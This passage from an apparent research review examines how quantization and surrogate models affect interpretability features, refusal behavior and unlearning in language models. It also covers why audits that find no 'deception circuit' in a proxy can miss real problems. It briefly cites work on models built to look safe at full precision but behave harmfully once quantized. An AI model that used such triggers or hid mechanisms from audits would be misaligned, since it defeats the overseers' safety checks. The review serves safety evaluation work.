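At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text better than at full precision, even though nearly a fifth of its features had degraded. When Duan gave the model more context for each prediction, perplexity at 6 bits was also 3.5% better than at full precision. He suggests that mild rounding may act as regularization but did not establish it. The unquantized model's perplexity was 459 under one procedure and 46 under the other, so small percentage changes warrant some caution. A developer who checked only perplexity would have seen no reason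 to doubt an interpretation of the original.

Most features that failed to survive at 6 bits were still partly preserved. At a correlation of 0.7, a feature's strength in the copy accounts for about half the variation in its strength in the original (0.7² = 0.49). A researcher would still recognize such a feature, but an alarm that depends on its exact strength could miss cases. Even a perfect correlation doesn't rule this out, because correlation ignores uniform changes in scale. A feature that became half as strong everywhere would still have a correlation of 1. For Pythia at 6 bits, the survival rate is 80% with a correlation cutoff of 0.8, but 44% with a cutoff of 0.95.

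Weak features were the most fragile. In Duan's tests on Gemma, only 5% of features in the bottom quarter by highest activation survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% in the top quarter. Given one Gemma feature that survived and one that didn't, a prediction based on four statistics from the full-precision model ranked the survivor higher about 97% of the time. An auditor could therefore identify the features at risk before quantization. Removing small weights instead of rounding them damaged largely the same features, which supports Duan's explanation that weak signals are easily lost in noise of any kind.

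Features that were active more often tended to be more vulnerable, so rarity alone did not make a feature fragile. But Duan counted only features active on more than 1 in 1,000 tokens, which excluded more than half of the Gemma SAE's 16,384 features. A feature that responds to a rare and dangerous request could easily be among the features left out.

The study covered two small models and a simple form of rounding. It also relied on an SAE trained on full-precision activations, which may give inaccurate results for a representation that has shifted but still serves the same function. For example, rounding may add noise in a direction that later layers do not use. If the SAE's features depend on that direction, they will appear blurred even though the computation is unaffected. Duan did not test whether blurred features still have the same effect on the output.

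### Measurements that barely change

Other measurements suggest that quantized models stay close to their originals. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared models at 16, 8 and 4 bits (NF4). It counted "dead" neurons, whose activation stays at or near zero on every input in a dataset. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. Quantization also usually had little effect on the models' confidence or on how well that confidence matched their accuracy.

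These totals could miss changes in individual neurons. The number of dead neurons stays the same if one neuron dies and a dead one becomes active, or if a live neuron starts responding to something else. Singh and Sajjad's count of neurons that contribute strongly to predictions was less stable. In the first layer of Mistral-7B, it fell from 513 at 16 bits to 142 at 4 bits, while in some other models the total rose.

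Directions that researchers calculate from many examples are also stable under quantization. Bhandari and Wade studied steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. They extracted steering directions separately from full-precision and quantized versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the quantized and full-precision directions was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 with NF4. However, NF4 lowered Mistral's accuracy on mathematics problems from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering, so a model can lose ability even when its steering directions stay similar.

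*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) tested whether an intervention fitted on the original model also works in its quantized copy. The intervention used maps that steer Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B away from toxic text. Applying these maps unchanged to the NF4 copies did not significantly increase toxicity compared with refitting them on the copies. This is stronger evidence than similar geometry, because the full-precision result correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on the quantized model. But a steering direction averages over many examples, so errors that vary between examples partly cancel, which doesn't happen for a feature that has to be right on each token.

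### Why predictions stay stable

Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, investigated why errors from dozens of rounded layers don't ruin the output. They mainly studied Qwen3-32B in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. Let e_ℓ be the difference between the two models' activations after block ℓ, and d_ℓ the difference that block ℓ adds. Then e_ℓ = e_{ℓ−1} + d_ℓ, and so

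‖e_ℓ‖² = ‖e_{ℓ−1}‖² + ‖d_ℓ‖² + 2 e_{ℓ−1} · d_ℓ

The last term is negative when the new error points against the inherited one. For example, if the inherited error has length 3 and the new one length 1, the total is about 3.16 when they are at right angles but 2 when they are directly opposed. In the trained model, this opposition canceled about half of the squared error that the first 48 of its 64 blocks added. A version with random weights had almost no cancellation, and its final error was 5.5 times as large, although rounding had changed its weights by nearly the same proportion.

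Chen and colleagues then removed the opposition in blocks 17 to 48 while keeping each new error the same size, and the final error relative to the size of the activations nearly tripled. Almost all the opposition came from the blocks' response to inaccurate inputs rather than from the rounding of their own weights. The same pattern appeared with round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ.

The geometry of the output layer also limits how much quantization changes token scores. Quantization rotated the final activations by about 12.5 degrees on average, but changed their angle with a typical token's weight vector by only 0.16 degrees. This is because the activations have thousands of dimensions, so most of a rotation has little effect on any one token's score. The scores of the highest-ranked tokens changed least in relative terms.

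On this account, cancellation limits the internal error without removing it, so predictions can stay fairly stable while features blur. The final activations differed from the original model's by about a quarter of their length. Accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points on average, but the most likely next token changed at 8% to 13% of positions. Chen and colleagues also left about 0.28% of positions out of their averages because errors there grew abnormally large. Those positions could matter a great deal to someone looking for rare failures.

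### Degraded signals and collapsed computations

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways quantization makes a model fail. In signal degradation, the model still follows the original's steps, but less precisely. In computation collapse, important components stop working and the information is lost in the early layers.

One study tested GPTQ copies of four models on facts such as the capital of a country. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 27% of the facts that the original had answered correctly, and the other three 4-bit copies were each wrong on about 12%. The 4-bit copies usually still ranked the correct answer near the top. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero and the correct answer typically ranked in the thousands. The study compared the copies' internals with the originals' to see whether 2-bit quantization caused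 the same kind of damage as 4-bit, only more severe.

| Test | 4-bit copies | 2-bit copies |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the original's activations at the subject of the sentence | Correct answer recovers | Almost no response |
| Set activations to zero at each position and layer | Same critical places as in the original | No clear critical places |
| Compare the most active 1% of MLP neurons | High overlap | Overlap of about 0.1 |
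| Keep sensitive weights more precise | 34% to 68% of the lost facts return | No useful recovery |

Amplifying the signal at the layer where the 4-bit model was most confident raised recovery to between 64% and 81%. In contrast, rounding the first two of Llama's 32 layers to 2 bits cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on facts that the 4-bit model had answered correctly. The remaining 30 full-precision layers could not restore the lost information.

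If a copy shows signal degradation, an auditor can probably reuse an account of which layers and positions matter, but she needs to measure signal strengths again because an answer that narrowly ranked first in the original may not do so in the copy. If the computation has collapsed, she should discard the interpretation, because the steps it describes no longer take place. Zhou and colleagues say the two failure modes are not strictly tied to particular bit widths, so she should test the copy itself instead of relying on its bit width. Their evidence comes mainly from factual recall, and another behavior in the same copy might fail differently.

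Some researchers already use partly quantized models to search for circuits. *PAHQ* (2025) describes a method that keeps critical attention heads at high precision during the search. The method cut search time by about 80% with only a slight loss of performance. This fits the idea that moderate rounding leaves a mechanism recognizable, but the experiments used GPT-2-family models and protected the most important heads from rounding.

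### Less repair in larger models

When a circuit loses signal, other components can compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads seem to do. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using indirect object identification, the task of choosing between two names. They rounded only the attention heads that retrieve the correct name. With deliberately poor rounding settings, ten of these heads in Pythia-410M lost 1.70 logits of direct support for the correct name, but the model's preference for that name fell by only 0.54 logits.

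Part of the difference came from heads that normally lower the answer's score but lowered it less when the signal was weaker. Other heads and MLP blocks also contributed more than before. In a comparison across model sizes with better 4-bit settings, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, though not steadily. In the OPT family, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion.

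An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that a small model's circuit is intact. Developers also cannot assume that a rounding method that does little visible harm in a small model will be equally harmless in a larger one.

These results could be compatible with the strong cancellation that Chen and colleagues found in a 32-billion-parameter model, although the two seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues rounded every block and measured the error in the whole activation vector, whereas Gupta and colleagues damaged selected heads and followed one signal. Much of the total error could cancel in a large model while a particular circuit stays damaged. Gupta and colleagues also left the suppressing heads at full precision, so the amount of repair could differ when the whole model is rounded.

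### Same prediction, different explanation

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, examined image classifiers instead of language models. They rounded the weights of five networks to 8 and 4 bits and used two explanation methods to produce heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. Grad-CAM calculates its heatmap from gradients in a late layer, while LIME alters parts of the image and fits a simple local surrogate to the resulting predictions. The table gives the average correlation between the quantized networks' heatmaps and the full-precision ones.

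| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

EfficientNet-B0's classification accuracy fell only slightly after quantization, so accuracy alone would not have revealed how much its explanations changed. Some of that change may be noise, however, because LIME relies on random alterations of the input. Running LIME twice on the unquantized network would show how much the explanations vary without quantization.

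Rabbi and colleagues also removed the regions that each heatmap ranked highest and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell, then ran the reverse test by adding regions back to a blurred image. Most scores changed little after quantization, so they infer that the features behind the predictions hardly changed. But similar scores show only that the new heatmaps are about as good as the old ones, because two different heatmaps can each identify regions that matter to their own network. An auditor should explain the quantized network directly rather than reuse heatmaps from the original.

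When quantization turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the Grad-CAM heatmaps from before and after quantization were usually negatively correlated. This may be partly because the task had only two classes, such as pizza and steak. Evidence for one class is evidence against the other, so the heatmap for the new answer could look like the reverse of the old one.

### Bit width, method or measure

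Nearly every measure gets worse between 8 and 4 bits, so bit width explains the broad trend. But it can't explain why results differ at 4 bits, where Duan found that only 12% of Gemma's features survived, while others found stable neurons and directions.

The rounding method probably accounts for much of that gap. The perplexity of Duan's 4-bit copy of Gemma was 46% higher than the original's, while the increase in loss that Chen and colleagues measured for Qwen3-32B corresponds to a rise in perplexity of only 2% to 4%. Both used round-to-nearest, but the NVFP4 format that Chen and colleagues used gives each small block of weights its own scale, so one large weight reduces the precision of fewer others. Their model was also about 16 times larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the format from that of size.

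At 6 and 7 bits, the choice of measure matters more. Duan's copies predicted text about as well as the original, but many features had blurred, a change that perplexity and counts of dead neurons can't detect. The image classifiers are a cleaner example, because the same 8-bit copy of EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.67 with Grad-CAM and 0.23 with LIME. The network's design also matters. With the same bit width, rounding method and measure, DenseNet161 scored 0.99 and EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.23.

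Researchers could separate these causes by running activations from several 4-bit copies of Gemma-2-2B, made with round-to-nearest, GPTQ and NF4, through the same SAE. They could then ablate the blurred features in each copy to check whether they still affect the output as they did in the original.

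## Whether safety behavior survives quantization

A feature can become less distinct inside a quantized model without changing what the model does, so researchers have to test a copy's behavior to find out whether it is still safe. In published tests, storing the weights at 8 bits usually leaves refusals almost unchanged. At 4 bits, some copies refuse slightly more often than the original, while others refuse less than a third as often.

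### Refusal rates, flips and combined scores

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Some benchmarks instead report the share it fulfills. Researchers label the answers using either a list of typical refusal phrases or a second language model as a judge.

A flip is a request that one version refuses and the other answers. The refusal rate shows only the balance between flips in the two directions. Suppose a tester sends the same 200 harmful requests to an original and its copy:

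| | Copy refuses | Copy answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Original answers | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Both versions refuse 80% of the requests, but they behave differently on 40 of them. An audit of the original would have listed 20 requests as safe that the copy answers. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measure this kind of loss with a figure they call ConditionalFlip:

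ConditionalFlip = (requests the original refuses and the copy answers) / (requests the original refuses)

Here it is 20/160, or 12.5%. The measure ignores flips toward refusal, so even a copy that is safer overall can have a positive value. It is most useful alongside the refusal rate. If a study reports only refusal rates, the drop between them gives a minimum. A fall of 10 percentage points means that at least 10% of requests flipped away from refusal.

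Trustworthiness scores combine tests of several properties, such as refusal, truthfulness and bias. They can hide more than a refusal rate can, because a gain in truthfulness can offset a loss of refusals. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) compute such a score by adding up normalized changes from several benchmarks, and they warn readers to compare the totals only within one model family.

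### Fewer refusals at the same quality

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* compares 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Most are in GGUF, a file format common on home computers, at several bit widths. Another 11 are 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. The study labels a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality improves or stays within 2 points of the original's while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition, seven of them made with AWQ or GPTQ. Quality in the table is BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

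| Model | Method | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4 bits | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4 bits | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4 bits | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4 bits | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
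| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A developer who tested safety only where quality had dropped would have approved all nine. She could not have corrected for this with a formula either, because in each of the study's 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

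GGUF copies at 5 to 8 bits did much better. Their refusal rates, based on a judge model's labels, changed by at most 2.7 points. The largest change at 4 bits was also 2.7 points, although one of the six 4-bit copies was rejected after the study's other safety checks.

The size of a loss can depend on who labels the answers. Under the judge's labels, no 3-bit GGUF copy changed by more than 8.2 points, compared with the 13.6 points in the table. The AWQ and GPTQ losses hold up better, since the judge also found falls of more than 50 points there. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 answers, and this didn't change the classification of any dangerous copy.

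The refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests in a model's activations, did not help identify the dangerous copies. Its cosine similarity with the original's stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals, so a stable refusal direction is weak evidence of stable behavior. The dangerous copies were easier to identify from the wording of their refusals, which began in more varied ways. A score built from four features of refusal wording flagged all nine dangerous copies, plus one that narrowly missed the definition of dangerous, and put 23 of the 45 quantized copies in a low-risk group. The score's weights and cutoffs came from these same copies, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

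### Uneven losses across tests and languages

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) looked for differences between kinds of safety behavior. They compared Qwen3-4B at 16 bits with an 8-bit copy and two 4-bit copies, one made with AWQ and the other with a simpler method (INT4). They used 300 prompts per test and a judge model.

| Test | 16 bits | 8 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
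| Fulfills unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Goes along with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Handles ordinary user requests | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

With 300 prompts, two rates near 15% can differ by about 6 points by chance, so the first row does not establish that the rate changed. The 11-point rise in deception at INT4 is harder to attribute to chance. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that many of the deception prompts are morally gray, while the unsafe requests are blatant. Rounding is most likely to change the model's answer on borderline requests like the deception prompts.

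Their multiple-choice tests showed no such pattern. Scores for bias, truthfulness and ethics changed about as much as scores for general knowledge. A developer who relied on multiple-choice safety tests would have missed the change in what the model would write.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to lose much more. At INT4, the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But the share of its answers that the researchers classed as incoherent for repeating the same phrases also rose, from 3.1% to 42%. A judge may count rambling text as compliance when it contains no refusal, so part of the increase probably reflects a loss of ability rather than real help with harmful tasks.

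In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions and on 450 harmful medical requests. Qwen2.5-7B was among the most stable in accuracy. At 4 bits with GPTQ, its scores on two sets of exam questions fell by less than 2%, but its refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, a relative drop of 17.8%. The absolute drop of 6.6 percentage points is only slightly more than chance could produce with 450 requests. At least one in six of the original model's refusals disappeared, and possibly more, because new refusals could have offset some losses.

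Meditron-7B lost a larger share of its refusals, 28.3%, but it had refused only 10.2% of requests before quantization, so the loss was about 13 refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more at 4 bits than at 16. Refusals barely changed at 8 bits. The choice of model affected refusals more than quantization did, since refusal rates at full precision ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%.

The effect of quantization on safety also depends on the language of the request. Al Hakim and colleagues sent harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With 4-bit GPTQ, the share of safe answers from Qwen-2.5-7B was stable in English (87.1% before, 87.0% after) but fell by 6.8 points in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic. Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.6 points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic. An English test would have missed most of the change, although some of the lost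 safe answers may have become nonsense, which the study counted separately, instead of harmful advice.

### Compressing a model's working memory

Operators can also weaken refusals without changing the weights, by quantizing the KV cache. This cache holds two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token in every layer of the model. It takes up much of the memory in long conversations, so operators often quantize it. A tester who checks the exact weight file that people use can still miss this change, because the cache is quantized only when the model runs.

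Xu and colleagues tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, keeping the weights at 16 bits. The table shows ConditionalFlip on 520 harmful requests, before and after a repair the researchers chose for each model.

| Model | Bits in cache | Refusals lost | Repair | Lost after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | Finer scales | 2.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 1.9% |
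| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | Finer scales | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.8% | Finer scales | 0.2% |

Refusal behavior could collapse abruptly. Gemma lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. The collapse could also be hard to notice, since Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits. But Qwen's perplexity rose more than a thousandfold at 6 bits, so an ordinary quality check would have caught that failure.

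With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B's responses flipped in both directions. It refused 85.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. An average refusal rate over both kinds of request would have suggested a more cautious model, even though it had lost much of its ability to distinguish harmless requests from unsafe ones.

Xu and colleagues trace the losses to shared scales. A few channels of the key and value vectors have a far wider range than the rest and, like unusually large weights, reduce the precision of any others that share their scale. Refusals suffer if they depend on those other channels. To test this, the researchers quantize one layer at a time, find the layer where the model loses the most refusals, and compare a shared scale with a separate scale for every channel:

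PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with a shared scale)

A value near 100%, as in Gemma, means that separate scales prevent nearly all the damage, so the recommended repair is to give each group of 64 channels its own scale. Finer scales hardly helped Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 54.5%, but keeping its first two layers at 16 bits did. The repairs typically increased the cache's memory use by 3% to 7%, although Phi's increased it by 47%. Xu and colleagues report that the diagnostic identified the right repair for all nine main models and one from another family. But in one test, finer scales increased Llama-3.1-8B's lost refusals by 46%, so an operator should measure refusals again after any repair.

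### Copies that refuse as often or more

Quantization sometimes appears to improve safety. Al Hakim and colleagues cite two earlier studies. Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that moderate quantization may improve resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), and Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) found quantized models harder to attack with prompts developed on other models, but easier to attack directly. In Al Hakim and colleagues' own tests, AWQ lowered the share of harmful English requests that Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled on one benchmark from 9.7% to 9.0%.

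If rounding acts as noise on borderline decisions, it should produce some small gains like these, since noise can turn compliance into refusal as well as the reverse. Losses should still be more common in well-behaved models, because a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests has 19 refusals it could lose for every one it could gain.

Developers can also design quantization to protect safety. Al Hakim and colleagues give each weight θ a score:

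SafeScore(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_gen(θ)

I_safe is the average squared gradient of the loss on a set of harmful requests, and I_gen is the same quantity for ordinary text. β balances the two. A similar score measures importance for fairness. The method keeps the weights with the highest combined scores at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of safe answers in Korean to 66.1%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary AWQ.

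In that result, the full-precision model scored only 15.2%, 51 points below the quantized copy. The copy's behavior therefore changed, and the audit of the original no longer describes it. The method also kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, for an average of about 11 bits per weight. An ordinary 8-bit copy is smaller, and the 8-bit methods in the same study mostly stayed close to the original. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits, for an average of about 6.4 bits, still reduced harmful answers on two English benchmarks, but accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell by 2.7 points.

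In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. They train a simple linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests in the activations of the original, safety-trained model. When they quantize the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, they adjust the rounding settings to keep activations for harmless requests close to their previous values and push those for harmful requests toward the "harmful" side of the classifier. For Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on data with different shares of malicious examples, the average harmful score fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy fell by less than a point. This improvement is relative to the damaged model, so it is not evidence that ordinary 8-bit rounding makes a model whose refusals are intact safer.

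### What separates the cases

The number of bits explains part of the pattern. Rounding weights to 8 bits rarely changed refusals much. One exception was SmoothQuant, which also rounds activations and left Gemma-7B producing only invalid answers. Serious losses were common at 2 or 3 bits.

The number format can matter as much as the number of bits. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals with evenly spaced 8-bit values in its cache, 7.1% with one 8-bit floating-point format and 30.3% with another that has fewer digits of precision. Copies can also behave differently when the model, bit width and method are all the same. Twagirayezu and Mitra made two 4-bit GPTQ copies of Llama-3.1-8B that differed only in the sample text used to tune the rounding. One answered 53.1% of medical exam questions correctly and the other 26.9%. They did not compare the two copies' refusals,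 but with a difference that large, it is risky to assume that a result for one 4-bit GPTQ copy holds for another.

Larger models usually change less. GPTQ lowered Llama 3.2's refusal rate by 68 points at 1 billion parameters and by 21 at 3 billion. Al Hakim and colleagues cite Kharinaev and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models also behaved more consistently across quantization methods. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-Small (24 billion parameters) avoided the losses seen in Mistral-7B. However, some larger models still lost refusals. Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals with a 2-bit cache, and Mixtral (46.7 billion parameters) lost 10.2% with a 4-bit cache, far more than Llama-3.1-8B.

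Studies disagree partly because they use different tests. After 4-bit GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Al Hakim and colleagues' multiple-choice safety test fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, but the share of harmful requests it fulfilled on another benchmark rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Apparently quantization made the model much worse at the test format but only slightly more likely to fulfill harmful requests. The opposite happened with Qwen3-4B, whose multiple-choice scores looked normal while its written answers got worse.

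Refusal tests also can't distinguish a copy that no longer recognizes danger from one that recognizes it and complies anyway. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell them apart. The method uses the model's activations just before it starts its answer to identify which words it is ready to use, then checks whether words about risk and refusal are more common for dangerous requests than for harmless ones with alarming wording. A developer could use the result to decide what to repair.

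The losses in all these studies were accidental, but *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* cites work by Egashira and colleagues (2024) showing that someone can prepare a model to look safe at full precision but behave harmfully once quantized.

### Unlearned knowledge that returns

Unlearning makes small changes to a model's weights to suppress particular knowledge, and quantization can undo those changes. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on news articles or Harry Potter novels and then applied six unlearning methods. Some used gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less likely, and others used negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats that text as a rejected answer. Four of the six also protected other knowledge, either by continuing to train on text the model should keep (retain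 training) or by limiting the KL divergence from the model before unlearning on that text.

Those four methods left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The table gives scores out of 100 for how closely the models' continuations matched the real text of the novels.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
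| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL limit | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with KL limit | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The last row is a control, in which quantization did not produce knowledge in a model that had never had it. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a similar result, with models trained without the unwanted data gaining at most 2.8 points on any measure after quantization.

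Zhang and colleagues attribute the return of unlearned knowledge to the width of the rounding steps. If the largest weight is 200, neighboring 4-bit values are 25 apart, while 8-bit values are about 1.6 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 4, both values round to 0 at 4 bits. If this happens to most weights, the quantized model is nearly the same as a quantized copy of the model before unlearning. Two 2026 papers adopt this explanation. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* proposes unlearning with LoRA, and *QUAIL* takes quantization into account during unlearning.

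This explanation is incomplete. If each weight moves by 1, about one in 25 crosses a rounding boundary, and each weight that crosses changes by a full 25 when rounded, so the average change over many weights should survive. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, make this argument and identify rounding in the unlearning software itself as one reason it fails here.

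Zhang and colleagues' code stores weights in a 16-bit format whose values are farther apart for larger numbers. A training step typically changes a weight by about 0.00001 or less. Near 0.02, the available values are about 0.00012 apart, so the weight rounds back to its old value. Near 0.002, they are about 0.000015 apart, so the weight can change. As a result, 83% of the weights never changed, and nearly all the changes were in weights close to zero. Some 4-bit formats merge those weights into zero or a few values around it, which erases the changes.

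Yuan and Yuan then changed only how the software rounds each update. They used stochastic rounding, which goes up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. On the news articles, this lowered the score for matching the original text after 4-bit quantization from 30.2 to 0.09. But both models had unlearned too much. They scored 0 at full precision, while a model trained without the articles scores 20. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, stopping training earlier. Quantization then raised the score by an average of 24.9 points with the old rounding and 2.1 with stochastic rounding, over three runs of each.

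Not all the evidence agrees. Yuan and Yuan found that almost none of the text returned with AWQ and a common setting of GPTQ, even with the old rounding, while Zhang and colleagues had found that it returned with both methods. Zhang and colleagues' paper does not give the settings needed to explain the difference. In a smaller model, raising the learning rate by 40% also sharply reduced the return, although nearly all the changes were still in weights close to zero. The size of the changes therefore matters as well as their location. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead attributes the failure to forgetting that depends on a few directions in which small errors have large effects.

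The remedies can make the model worse in other ways. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This kept the novels from returning at 4 bits, but with one unlearning method the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Stochastic rounding can also damage knowledge the developer wants to keep unless she retunes the learning rate or stops training earlier. She therefore has to check both the forgotten and the retained knowledge again in the quantized copy.

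## Which audit conclusions a surrogate can support

When an auditor finds a harmful behavior in a surrogate, she can confirm or refute it in the original with one more test, by sending the original the same input. If she finds nothing, she has no input to send, so the value of her result depends on whether the surrogate would have shown the problem if the original had it.

### Finding and not finding

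Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) illustrate both cases. One network turns an activation of the original model into an English description, and a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Šekrst and Geld report that descriptions of activations from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. Anthropic's researchers then found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers in the fine-tuning data. The descriptions could have been wrong, but anyone with access to the data can confirm the fault in it without relying on them.

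If no description mentions deception, there is nothing similar to look up. The NLAs recovered only about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, and each read a single layer, so they could have missed the relevant information. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who mistakes the descriptions for a model's true thoughts will clear the model when no description is worrying.

Finding nothing can still be useful evidence if the auditor knows how often her method misses a real problem. Suppose she starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden harmful behavior, and her method would find 70% of such behaviors. If she finds nothing, her suspicion should fall to about 3%:

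0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 0.03

If the method would find only 5%, her suspicion should barely change, to 9.5%. The pharmacy auditor's decision tree could not have revealed the staff code, so a clean result from it should not have changed her view of that risk at all.

To estimate the detection rate, she could train 20 copies of the original with a different harmful behavior planted in each, build a surrogate of each copy, and ask a colleague to search the surrogates without knowing what to look for. If the colleague found 14 of the behaviors, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. Planted behaviors may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Barez and colleagues suggest a similar approach for comparing interpretability methods, using artificial tasks whose circuits researchers already know.

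### No deception circuit in the proxy

Barez and colleagues ask whether researchers who find no "deception circuit" in a readable proxy can conclude that the original is safe. Written out in full, the argument would be:

1. Researchers searched the proxy and found no deception circuit.
2. So the proxy has no deception circuit.
3. The proxy closely reproduces the original's behavior.
4. So the original has no deception circuit.
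5. A model with no deception circuit does not deceive.
6. So the original does not deceive.

Moving from 1 to 2 requires a search that would have found the circuit if it existed. Researchers often examine only the components with the highest attribution scores, such as the top 10%. They may also overlook a feature that contributes to deception if its description seems harmless.

Barez and colleagues object mainly to the move from 2 and 3 to 4, because two networks can behave alike while using different algorithms. The missing premise is that every mechanism by which the original could deceive has a recognizable counterpart in the proxy. Interventions like the "Texas" experiment can't establish this, because they start from a feature of the proxy and test whether it matters in the original. A proxy could pass every such test and still omit one of the original's mechanisms.

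Evidence for the missing premise has to come from studying the original model. Researchers can measure how much of the original's computation the surrogate fails to reproduce on prompts where deception would be advantageous, or test with the planted behaviors described above. Barez and colleagues also propose a theoretical limit on how far the internal computations of two models can differ for a given reconstruction accuracy. As the example of the two adding networks showed, such a limit can't be based on final outputs alone.

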